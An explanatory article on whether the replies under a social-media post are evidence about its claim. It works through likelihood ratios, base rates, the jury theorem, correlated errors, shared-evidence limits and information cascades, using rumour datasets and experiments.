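# Do many replies to a claim show whether it is true? Crowd judgment in social-media threads

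## What it means for replies to be evidence about a claim

On most social-media platforms, anyone who reads a post can reply publicly. A reply thread is a post that makes a claim, together with all the direct and nested replies to it. A reply's stance is whether it supports, denies or questions the claim, or comments without judging it. Many readers rely on these replies when deciding what to believe. Researchers in statistics, psychology and computer science have asked whether the replies as a group carry information about the truth of the claim, and when they stop doing so.

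Suppose a post written during a siege reports a second gunman in the building. An hour later, 70 of its 100 replies support it. How much more should a reader believe the report after seeing that number?

If 70 of 100 replies support a breaking news report, a reader can't tell from that number alone whether the report is true. The reader also needs to know how people reply when a claim of this sort is false. If breaking news draws about 70% support whether it is true or not, the replies shouldn't change how much the reader believes the report. If true claims draw about 70% support and false ones about 40%, the same replies are evidence that the report is true, because they are typical for a true claim and unusual for a false one.

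The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable an observed pattern of replies is if the claim is true than if it is false. Above 1 the pattern favours the claim, below 1 it counts against it, and in the case where true and false claims both draw 70% the ratio is 1. For the 70-against-40 case the answer depends on how much threads vary around those averages. If half of all threads under true claims end up near 70% support, and one in ten threads under false claims does, the ratio is 5. If instead each of the 100 people had judged the claim with no influence or source in common, the ratio would come out at about 96 million, and nobody should bet at those odds on the word of a hundred strangers. (The jury theorem, the classical result on majority votes, relies on that kind of independence.)

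### Base rates, and two questions that are easy to confuse

To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability that the claim is true, the reader also needs the base rate, which is the share of claims of this kind that are true. The base rate gives the odds before reading the replies, and by Bayes' theorem, multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after reading them. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* shows how much the base rate can matter. A drug test flags 95% of heroin users and 10% of everyone else, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If 3% of the population use heroin, a randomly chosen person who tests positive is only about 23% likely to be a user.

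For rumours, the base rate depends heavily on who collected them and how. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) studied 330 Twitter threads about rumours from nine news stories, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. Journalists on the team judged that 159 threads concerned true rumours and 68 false ones, so 70% of the settled threads were about true rumours. The other 103 stayed unverified. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) reused most of this material as training data for RumourEval, a contest for software that reads rumour threads, and added 28 new threads as a test. Of these, 8 were true, 12 false and 8 unverified, which gives a base rate of 40% among the settled threads. A thread with a likelihood ratio of 5 would leave a reader 92% sure of the claim in the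 first collection and 77% sure in the second.

The 70% figure also shows how easy it is to confuse whether most repliers are right with whether replies to true claims differ from replies to false ones. A crowd that supported all 227 settled rumours would have been right 70% of the time, but its support would have been worthless as evidence because the 68 false rumours would have received equal support. The actual crowd seems to have come close to this. Zubiaga and colleagues report that the prevalent tendency was to support every rumour while it was still unverified.

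Replies can also be good evidence when the majority is wrong. Suppose true claims reliably get about 90% support and false ones about 70%. The majority then supports every false claim, but anyone who knows the two figures can tell true claims from false ones almost perfectly, and should take 70 supporting replies out of 100 as a sign that the claim is false.

To judge a claim from its replies, a reader needs a crowd signal, which is any feature of the replies as a group that differs between true and false claims. The obvious candidate is the share of replies that support the claim. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026), a paper on deciding which suspect posts human checkers should see first, uses a wider set of measures, such as entropy (roughly, how evenly responses spread over the possible types) and the tendency of one type of response to follow another.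 It looks for the weighted combination that best separates the labelled groups, an approach that doesn't require the majority to be right.

Researchers often measure how well a signal separates true claims from false ones with the AUC, or "area under the curve". If every claim has a score, such as its share of supporting replies, the AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn true claim scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The measure is also familiar in medicine, where *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) described it as the probability that a random diseased subject ranks as more suspicious than a random healthy one. In the 90-against-70 example the AUC is close to 1, even though the majority is wrong about every false claim. The crowd that supports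 everything has a majority that is right 70% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but readers can't use it to work out how much one particular thread should change their belief in a claim.

Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Social Correction on Social Media*, showed 150 Australian undergraduates ten true and ten false claims, each as a single tweet. The students judged each claim, wrote a supporting or denying reply to match, and said whether they would really have posted it. They would have posted 342 supporting replies, 68% of them to true claims, and 323 denying replies, 79% of them to false claims. True claims would therefore have received 233 supporting replies and 68 denying ones (77% support), while false claims would have received 109 and 255 (30% support). A reply to a true claim is about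 2.6 times as likely to be supportive as a reply to a false one, and a reply to a false claim is about 3.1 times as likely to be a denial as a reply to a true one.

That is a better signal than the invented 70 and 40, but it is in tension with the finding that Twitter users supported more or less every live rumour. Differences between the two settings probably explain much of the gap. The students had to take a side, had no earlier replies to follow, and judged claims drawn from fact-checking sites and mainstream news outlets. The Twitter users were reacting to events still in progress.

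### Galton's ox, and how a thread differs from it

The idea that many unremarkable judgments can add up to a good one is usually traced to a 1906 livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. They paid sixpence to enter, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible entries and analysed the remaining 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported that the median guess was 1,207 lb and the true weight 1,198 lb, an error of under 1%. Individual guesses were generally much less accurate, with a quarter below 1,162 lb and another quarter above 1,236 lb. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct small errors in the published figures. The median guess was really 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton gave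 only later in answer to a reader's letter, was also 1,197 lb.

The journalist James Surowiecki made the contest famous. On his account every guess consists of some information and some error, and if the errors scatter in different directions they cancel in the average and leave the information behind. Surowiecki (2004), in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, lists four conditions for this to work:

- Diversity of opinion: each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts.
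- Independence: the opinions of those nearby do not determine a person's own.
- Decentralisation: people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- Aggregation: some mechanism turns the private judgments into a collective one.

He adds that the crowd must have some information to begin with. Averaging the guesses of people who know nothing about a subject produces a stable but uninformed estimate.

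When we average guesses at a weight, a guess of 1,100 lb offsets one of 1,300 lb. Errors about a yes-or-no claim don't cancel this way, because everyone who gets it wrong is wrong in the same direction. A majority vote therefore succeeds only when right judgments outnumber wrong ones. Surowiecki's closest example is the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where the studio audience picked the right one of four answers 91% of the time and the knowledgeable friends whom contestants phoned were right almost 65% of the time. He concedes that the two groups did not always face the same questions.

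The larger differences are in how a thread forms. Galton valued his cards because the fee deterred jokers, the prize gave people a reason to try, and the guesses were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory". Repliers pay no fee and win no prize for accuracy. They choose to reply, so they may not resemble the people who read the post and didn't. In the experiment by Vithanage and colleagues, the students would have kept more than three quarters of their judgments to themselves. Repliers can also read earlier replies before writing their own, and may go along with them.

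Most replies do not judge the claim. *Measuring What Counts* (2020) reports that in the enlarged 2019 version of the RumourEval data, 14% of posts support the rumour, 7% deny it, 7% question it, and 72% are comments. At those rates, a thread of 100 replies would have about 21 that take a side, so the siege post with its 70 supporters would be very unusual. In the 2017 version, 71% of the posts that took a side were supportive, though the counts include the posts that started the threads, which probably inflates the figure. That percentage also pools true, false and unverified rumours, so readers can't use it to tell whether support is a sign of truth unless it is broken down by whether the rumours were true.

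Even the stance of a reply is hard to classify reliably. When Derczynski and colleagues had crowd workers label the replies, the agreement rate was only 62%, compared with 81% for the posts that opened the threads. The researchers also suspect that many comments imply support, because people who discuss a report without disputing it have usually accepted it.

Galton read every legible card, but a reader of a thread sees the replies that the platform puts first, so two readers of the same thread may see different replies. According to the help pages of X, formerly Twitter, replies do not always appear in chronological order, and a reply can rank higher if the original author has answered it, if the reader follows the person who wrote it, or if that person pays for a subscription. Authors can also restrict who may reply, even midway through a conversation, and the number beside the reply icon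 counts only direct replies. In July 2026 X began to give more prominence to posts and replies between people who follow each other, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). On Instagram, Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system* describes a ranking by predicted interest that also favours comments people are less likely to report.

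Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, add that judging a story differs from guessing an ox's weight, because people who write false stories often design them to fool readers. A good deception leads many people to make the same mistake, and averaging their judgments does not remove an error they all share.

### Adding up judgments, or finding one decisive reply

So far, replies have counted as votes, but a thread can also help because one person in it knows something. After the shooting on Ottawa's Parliament Hill in October 2014, a Twitter user posted a picture and said soldiers were back on guard at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. In the part of the thread that Derczynski and colleagues reproduce, one person replied that the post was apparently a hoax, and another did not believe there were soldiers in the area. A third wrote that the photo was taken that morning, before the shooting.

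Counted as votes, these three denials have equal weight. But the reply about the photo is different because a reader can check it. If the date is correct, the photo is not evidence that the soldiers had returned, however many replies support the claim. Adding up judgments means multiplying many likelihood ratios that are each fairly close to 1, while a single decisive reply has a very large or very small ratio.

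The harder a reply would be to produce if it were wrong, the more extreme the ratio. Zubiaga and colleagues recorded what kind of evidence each supporting, denying or questioning reply offered: first-hand experience, a link, a picture, a quotation from a source others can reach, a quotation from one they cannot, an argument, or nothing. If a photo is new, a link to an older, dated original is hard to find. Anyone can type "My friend said so", and a claim to have been at the scene is not much better evidence until somebody confirms it.

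Surowiecki calls "chasing the expert", or looking for the one person who knows, a serious mistake and advises asking the whole crowd instead. That seems right for guessing the ox's weight, since nothing on a card shows whether the guess is good, and he argues that the few people who beat the group in one contest seldom beat it in the next. But a reply can include the facts that support it, and the reader can check those facts without working out who the expert is.

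Crowd size matters differently for the two routes. More votes help only to the extent that they don't repeat one another. Repetition does no harm when the evidence is a decisive fact, and a bigger crowd is more likely to include someone who knows it. If one replier in 200 knows the fact and is willing to post it, a thread of 100 replies has a 39% chance of containing it and a thread of 500 has a 92% chance, assuming such people turn up at random. Whether anyone sees that reply depends on how replies are ranked, and a reader who looks only at the percentage of support will miss it.

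For 129 of the 227 rumour threads that turned out true or false, journalists working with Zubiaga and colleagues found a single tweet that settled the matter. They searched the whole timeline of each story, so the figure does not show how often the answer appeared in the replies.

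## Theory: when independent replies converge on the truth

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the oldest mathematical argument for trusting a majority, his jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a group of people who each judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that everyone has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one person is right carries no information about whether anyone else is. Under these assumptions, larger groups have more reliable majorities, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

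When n is odd, so that ties can't happen, the probability of a correct majority is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. Accuracy rises much more slowly with group size when each person is right only slightly more than half the time. At 51% accuracy, the majority in a group of 101 is right only 58% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 people to reach 98%. If each person is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. At 40% accuracy, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2%.

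The theorem holds because chance matters less in a larger group. With p = 0.6, we expect 60% of the group to be right, and the majority is wrong only if the actual share falls at least ten points below that. In a group of 11, the share typically differs from 60% by about 15 points, so a ten-point shortfall is common. In a group of 101, it typically differs by about 5 points, so a ten-point shortfall is rare.

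When each person is right more than half the time, adding two people to an odd-sized group makes the majority more likely to be right. The newcomers change the result only if the sides were one vote apart and both join the losing side. If each person is right 60% of the time, newcomers correct a wrong majority 1.5 times as often as they overturn a right one. This ratio is p/(1 − p) for a group of any size, where p is the chance that each person is right.

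A reader of a thread sees the whole split, which is more informative than the majority side alone. If repliers have the same probability p of being right about true and false claims, each supporting reply multiplies the odds that the claim is true by p/(1 − p), and each denial divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With p = 0.6, a split of 55 to 45 is as strong as 10 to 0, since both give a likelihood ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The percentage of supporters therefore means little without the number of replies. Six supporters out of ten give a ratio of 2.25, while 60 out of 100 give about 3,300.

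For a reader who knows how much support true and false claims usually draw, Condorcet's assumption of independence matters more than his assumption that people are right more than half the time. If true claims draw 90% support and false ones 70%, the share of support among many independent replies will be close to one of those figures, so the reader can tell which kind of claim it is.

### Unequal accuracy and misleading questions

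Real repliers differ in how much they know. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in the 1980s that when errors are independent and accuracies are known, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person is right. This follows from Bayes' theorem, because the likelihood ratios multiply and so their logarithms add. Somebody who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and somebody who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their saying that a claim is true is evidence that it is false.

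The optimal weights can be very unequal. A person with 90% accuracy should get about 5.4 times the weight of a person with 60% accuracy. In a group of one such expert and ten of the less accurate people, a simple majority is right 81% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. With optimal weights, the group is right just under 91% of the time, less than one percentage point better than the expert. Surowiecki's advice against chasing the expert therefore depends on not knowing who the expert is. Readers of a thread usually don't know, except when a replier has a long public record.

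When every reply counts equally, a larger crowd can be less reliable if the added people know less. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) generalised the theorem to groups whose members differ in accuracy. They showed that a very large group is almost surely right if its average accuracy is above one half and almost surely wrong if it is below. Such a group can therefore be right even if many members do worse than a coin toss, provided the others are accurate enough to keep the average above one half.

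Accuracy also varies from question to question, and this lowers the majority's accuracy more. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on four claims in five and 20% of the time on the fifth, which is misleading, so that they are right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 11 is then right 74% of the time, close to the 75% that the original theorem gives. But a majority of 101 is right only 80% of the time, instead of 98%. It gets almost all the ordinary claims right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so adding more people would make almost no difference.

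For threads, the most important distinction is between true and false claims. The majority is reliable on both only if people are more likely than not to support true claims, and also more likely than not to deny false ones. The students in the experiment by Vithanage and colleagues met this condition, but the Twitter users who supported nearly every unsettled rumour did not. Larger threads would only have made their majority more likely to be right about the true rumours and wrong about the false ones.

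Very specific claims can create the reverse problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel asked whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, the evidence probably fits 2.2 or 2.4 about as well, so most competent people would say no. Most people may likewise doubt a rumour that gives an exact number of hostages, even when it is true. Support from 30% of them could therefore be evidence that the rumour is true, if false claims of this kind get much less support.

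### Correlated errors and the effective number of replies

People who have never read each other's replies can still make the same mistakes. They may have seen the same evidence, share the same assumptions, or be working under the same bad conditions, such as noise or heat. A secret ballot prevents people from influencing one another but doesn't remove these common causes. When people share such causes of error, if one person gets a question wrong, the others are more likely to have got it wrong too.

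The variance of an average shows how much this costs. Score each reply 1 if it supports the claim and 0 if it denies it. Suppose that, among claims with the same truth value, each score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ. (We hold the truth value fixed because people who are good at judging claims will agree a lot, and that kind of agreement does no harm.) The average of n scores then has the variance

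[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. If we set the two equal and solve for m, we get the effective number of replies:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between replies, 100 replies are equivalent to about 9 independent ones. As the number of replies grows, the equivalent number of independent replies approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it never exceeds 10.

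| Correlation | 10 replies are worth | 100 replies are worth | 1,000 replies are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) varied the correlation between errors while keeping individual errors equally large. They put 600 people into groups of four and asked them to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds, on a scale without units. Everyone saw a thermometer reading that was always correct, though the researchers warned that it might not be. From the second round on, people also saw the other members' previous estimates. In some groups, the software added a separate random error of up to 5 points to each estimate for each viewer. In others, it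 added the error once, before storing the estimate, so everyone who saw that estimate saw the same wrong number.

In a group of four, any two viewers have two of their three sources in common, so with shared errors, the average errors they see have a correlation of 2/3. By the formula above, four signals with that correlation are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, so the noise in the group's average should have three times the variance it has with separate errors. In a group of N, the factor is N − 1. The measured correlation was 0.64, and the variance was about 2.6 times as large as with separate errors.

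Groups with shared errors spent 22% of rounds clustered around a wrong value, against 10% for groups with separate errors. People moved towards their peers' estimates to almost exactly the same degree in both, so the difference seems to come from the errors being shared, not from more conformity. Groups that saw unaltered estimates spent 16% of rounds clustered around a wrong value, which is not reliably different from 22%. The experiment is therefore evidence that shared errors are worse than separate ones, and weaker evidence that they are worse than none. It also tested groups of four people estimating a number, so the results may not apply to a hundred people judging a rumour.

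The first round of the same experiment shows that keeping people apart does not guarantee an accurate average. Before anyone had seen another person's estimate, the average guess was 14 to 18 units too low, depending on the condition. Salahshour and colleagues suspect that people found the higher readings implausible for a room. The version of the jury theorem for estimates requires individual errors to average zero, and these did not. Adding a thousand people with the same expectation about rooms would have made the average more precise without correcting the error.

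### What correlation does to a majority

The effective number describes the precision of an average. It is only a guide for majority votes, because two crowds whose members are equally accurate and equally correlated can differ greatly in how often the majority is right.

Two very large crowds of the same size can have the same average accuracy (0.6), the same correlation between members' judgments (0.1) and therefore the same effective number, yet differ widely in how often their majorities are right. In the first crowd, people judge nine claims in ten separately, and on the tenth they all repeat a single judgment that is right 60% of the time. Its majority is right 96% of the time. In the second crowd, everyone is 75.5% accurate on half of all claims and 44.5% accurate on the rest. Its majority is right only 50% of the time, which is less often than a single member.

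*Effective group size of majority vote accuracy in sequential decision-making* (Sekiguchi and Ohtsuki, 2015) avoids the problem by defining effective size as the number of independent voters whose majority would be equally accurate. In its model, people decide one after another, and some copy a person who has already decided. When people judging for themselves are right 70% of the time, and people try to copy 70% of the time, a group of 47 contains about 24 who judge for themselves. But the group's majority is only as accurate as that of about 13 independent voters. It is right roughly 94% of the time, compared with more than 99% if all 47 judged independently. The effective size is smaller than the number who judge for themselves because copying spreads unevenly. People who decide early tend to be copied more, so their mistakes are repeated in more votes.

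Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion still holds for correlated votes if their average correlation is low enough. Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on how often a quantity falls far below its expected value, gives a rough idea of how low. In a very large crowd with 60% individual accuracy, an average correlation of 0.01 guarantees a correct majority at least 81% of the time, however the correlation arises. To guarantee that the majority beats a single member, the correlation has to be below about 0.03. At 0.1 there is no useful guarantee, as shown by the crowd whose majority is right only half the time.

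Whether the average correlation stays low as the crowd grows depends on where new people get their information. If 1,000 repliers are in groups of ten, and each group repeats a different independent source, the average correlation is about 0.009 and the effective number is 100, the number of sources. Another thousand repliers with 100 new sources would double the effective number, but it would stay at 100 if they repeated the old sources. The effective number can keep growing with new sources because the upper limit of 1/ρ applies only when ρ stays fixed, and in that case ρ falls.

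A majority can be right even when some voters copy one influential person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical model in which each voter copies the same opinion leader with probability c and otherwise judges alone. Suppose those who judge alone are 60% accurate. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.6(1 − c), which stays above one half as long as c is below one sixth. A large enough crowd then outvotes the leader. If voters copy more often than that, the crowd is right only when the leader is.

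### The ceiling set by shared evidence

Additional people often bring no new evidence about the truth, although the models of limited correlation assume that each one brings some. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a trial in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury will almost certainly acquit. But every juror sees the same hair, and it still seems to prove guilt however large the jury is.

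In their model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the jurors' votes. The votes are independent of one another once we fix the evidence, but not if we fix only the truth. Suppose we know that the defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. We would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. On Condorcet's assumptions, we could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

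Dietrich and List define a juror's competence as the probability of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. If competence is above one half, a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the ideal observer's reading. As the jury grows, the probability that its verdict is true approaches, but does not exceed, the probability that the evidence points the right way. If everyone relies on one report that is right 80% of the time, the crowd can't be right more than 80% of the time.

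The ceiling also limits how much the replies should change a reader's belief in the claim. Suppose the report is right 80% of the time for true and false claims alike, and each replier reads it correctly with probability 0.7. Each replier is then 62% accurate, and a single supporting reply has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A lead of five supporters raises the ratio to 3.8, and no lead can raise it above 4, which is 0.8 divided by 0.2. For a 70-to-30 split, a reader who mistook the repliers for independent judges would calculate a ratio of about 320 million instead of about 4.

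The limit remains even when people read the report more accurately. If everyone in this example reads it correctly 90% of the time, individual accuracy rises from 62% to 74%, but the correlation between replies rises from about 0.11 to 0.53. A crowd of these readers, however large, is then worth no more than two independent ones. Near-unanimity in a large crowd doesn't help either, since it shows only that the report was easy to read. Dietrich and List conclude that if the law requires 95% certainty to convict, and evidence that points to guilt can justify only 90%, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

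Everyone who replies to a post has read it, and in the first hour of a breaking story many of them may have little other evidence. The limit on the crowd's accuracy rises when people bring evidence of their own. If the post says that a bridge has collapsed, each person who can see the bridge adds an observation, and the crowd becomes more like the independent voters in Condorcet's theorem. Even then, something may affect all the observations at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who run separate tests on one patient, whose physiology could make every test unreliable. Fog at night could similarly make every observation of the bridge unreliable.

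### Whether independence and accuracy can hold together

Franz Dietrich argued in 2008 that we are almost never justified in assuming both independence and above-chance accuracy for the same problem. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) call this a fundamental tension between the two premises. They argue that each premise is plausible only under a description of the problem that makes the other doubtful, although the two don't contradict each other.

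When people judge a rumour of a second gunman, we can describe their problem broadly, as judging a breaking news claim. It may then be reasonable to think that they are right more often than not, but their errors are not independent, because a convincing fake fools many of them at once. We can restore independence by describing the problem in full, including the specific photo, caption and early news report. Once these are fixed, what remains is mostly individual differences in judgment. But then we can't assume that people are more often right than wrong, because this particular photo and caption may mislead nearly everyone.

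Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this by keeping independence under the full description and weakening the assumption about accuracy. They require only that easy problems be at least as common as equally misleading ones. For example, people must be 70% accurate at least as often as they are 30% accurate. Larger crowds then still do better than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems on which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share on which they favour neither side. The weaker assumption can also fail. If people are 90% accurate on 40% of claims and 45% accurate on the other 60%, one person is right 63% of the time, while the majority of a huge crowd is right only about 40% of the time.

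Theorists who follow Ladha's approach can prove that a crowd's chance of being right approaches certainty as the crowd grows, if they assume that the average correlation fades as it does so. Dietrich and Spiekermann find infallible crowds so implausible that they doubt the premises of any theorem that implies them. The disagreement is largely about whether new people bring new information. Fading correlation seems a fair approximation when thousands of people can check a claim for themselves, such as a report of a power cut across a city. The shared-evidence ceiling is the better model for a rumour that rests on one anonymous post, where the hundredth reply probably adds almost nothing.

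Repliers may still have good reason to share what they know. Discussion makes their judgments more correlated, because they come to rely on the same sources, but it also shows them evidence they would otherwise have missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually improves accuracy, while granting that it can also spread misleading evidence or give a bad opinion leader influence. In the Ottawa thread, anyone who read and believed the reply about when the photo was taken would have had the same reason to reject the post. Ten denials based on that reply are hardly stronger evidence than one, but all ten are correct if the date is right.

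## Theory: copying earlier replies and choosing whether to reply

People who read the earlier replies before answering may each have good reason to go along with them, yet the thread can end up containing almost no evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each also has a private hint, all equally reliable. For 99 of them the hint favours B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint favours B, which cancels what the first choice revealed, so the second person goes by the 51% and also picks A. The third person learns nothing from that choice, because the second would have picked A with either hint, and so is in the same position as the second. The same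 is true of everyone after, so all 100 people end up in A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

### How a cascade forms, reply by reply

In what economists call an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their private evidence and copies the people before them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave the simplest version in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has independent private evidence that is right 70% of the time. People reply in order, seeing the earlier stances but not the evidence behind them. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced flips a coin. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), calls the first three people Ann, Bob and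 Carol.

Ann follows her own evidence. If she supports the claim, the odds that it is true become 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1.

If Bob's evidence agrees with Ann's support for the claim, he supports it too. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he flips a coin. Bob therefore supports a true claim with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 and a false one with probability 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. His support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.31, which brings them to 3.05 to 1.

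Carol sees two supporting replies. Evidence of her own against the claim would only reduce the odds from 3.05 to 1.31, which still favors the claim, so she supports it whatever her evidence. Everyone after her can work this out, so they learn nothing from her reply. They all face the same odds of 3.05 and also support the claim whatever their evidence.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their replies cancel and Carol starts afresh in Ann's position. Each new pair has a 79% chance of starting a cascade, so after ten people the chance that none has begun is about 0.04%. When the claim is true, a pair starts a supporting cascade with probability 0.595 and a denying one with probability 0.195. The wrong cascade therefore wins 0.195/0.79, or about 25%, of the time. For evidence of any accuracy p, the probability of ending in the right cascade is

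p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)].

A thousand unanimous supporting replies thus give odds of about 3 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 from Ann's reply alone. Their effective number is about 1.3 independent replies. A thread that split 990 to 10 would also give odds of about 3 to 1, because in this model all ten denials came early and ten early supporting replies cancelled them. Across many threads, the share of support would have an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.7 for the first reply alone.

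Copying earlier replies reduces accuracy most when each person's private evidence is weak. If that evidence is right 51% of the time, a cascade is right only 51.3% of the time, however many people join it, while the majority of a large enough group judging independently would almost always be right.

The exact figures depend on what people do when their information is balanced. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), people follow their own evidence in that case. Bob's reply is then as informative as Ann's, unanimous support gives odds of 5.4 to 1, and 15.5% of cascades are wrong. If people always copied instead, Bob's reply would add no information and 30% of cascades would be wrong. Under either rule, the thousandth reply adds no evidence about the claim.

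The crowd does worse when the first person to reply is slightly better informed than the rest. If everyone knows that Ann is right 71% of the time, Bob and everyone after him defer to her even when their own evidence disagrees, so the crowd is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from most junior to most senior. Threads have no such rule, so a well-known journalist who replies first could have the same effect as Ann.

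### What breaks a cascade

Since a cascade rests on the evidence of one or two people, a little public evidence can break it, however many people have joined. In the 70% example, if someone posts public evidence against the claim that is right only 57% of the time, that is just enough for the next person with private doubts to voice them, and replies become informative again. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for 1,000 people with 75% accuracy. The crowd ended in the right cascade 81% of the time with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one public item as good as a single person's evidence, and 98% with an average of ten such items. In a thread, the date of a photo could be such an item, if later repliers see it.

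Another remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. Banerjee shows that people might all agree to this before they know their place in the order. If the first 11 repliers judged the claim separately, each with a 70% chance of being right, their majority would be right 92% of the time, and everyone who came later could use the majority's judgment.

The same idea can work even when contributors have weak evidence. Kovalenko and Lukyanov (2026), in *Who Enters the Record?*, model an archive of recommendations that people pay to read and that records only the decisions of those who pay. People with strong evidence of their own have no reason to pay. If the archive starts with one recommendation that is right 75% of the time, every buyer copies it, and the archive never becomes more reliable. The archive does eventually identify the truth if it also records what each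 buyer would have chosen before reading and sometimes makes that first choice binding, which gives buyers a reason to choose honestly. This happens even though, in the worked example, the earliest of these first choices are right only about 58% of the time. Kovalenko and Lukyanov point out that the scheme needs enforceable choices and doesn't carry over directly to comments that people can freely retract.

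Cascades also depend on people having few ways to respond. In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, each action generally reveals a little of the person's private evidence, and the crowd converges on the truth. Adding only a few options is less reliable. In an example from the 2021 survey, people whose private evidence is right 70% of the time may answer 0, ½ or 1, and the penalty is the square of their error. The average penalty is 0.3 for taking a side and 0.25 for answering ½, so everyone answers ½ and nobody learns anything. With five options, the typical error of the eventual consensus falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Repliers who write "almost certainly fake" or "probably, but the time looks off" have something closer to Lee's continuous range, but counting them only as supporters or deniers loses that detail.

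The crowd also eventually gets the answer right if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, as Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000. However many supporting replies have accumulated, someone may still arrive with nearly conclusive evidence against the claim and say so. But learning can be very slow, and it stops if acquiring evidence takes even a little effort, because late arrivals then prefer to rely on the crowd. That seems a serious limit for threads, since checking a claim takes effort and agreeing takes almost none.

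The cascade model assumes that people see only what others chose, which is its least realistic assumption for replies. The 1992 paper acknowledges that the crowd would converge on the truth if people could also share their evidence credibly and without effort. Repliers can state their reasons, so a thread can be a better guide to the truth than the model predicts. How much better depends on whether they give reasons that readers can check.

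### Mistaking copies for independent opinions

Everyone in the cascade model understands that later replies are copies. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) doubt that real people fully account for this copying when they see all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug.

Eyster and Rabin (2010) worked out what happens if people make no allowance for copying and treat every earlier choice as independent evidence. After 100 people in a row choose one restaurant, a rational observer counts at most two pieces of evidence, while a naive one counts 100. Threads of rational people and threads of naive people may still look identical. In the yes-or-no model in *Learning to Unlearn* (2025), both rational and naive cascades start once the first two people agree, but afterwards rational confidence stays fixed while naive confidence keeps growing.

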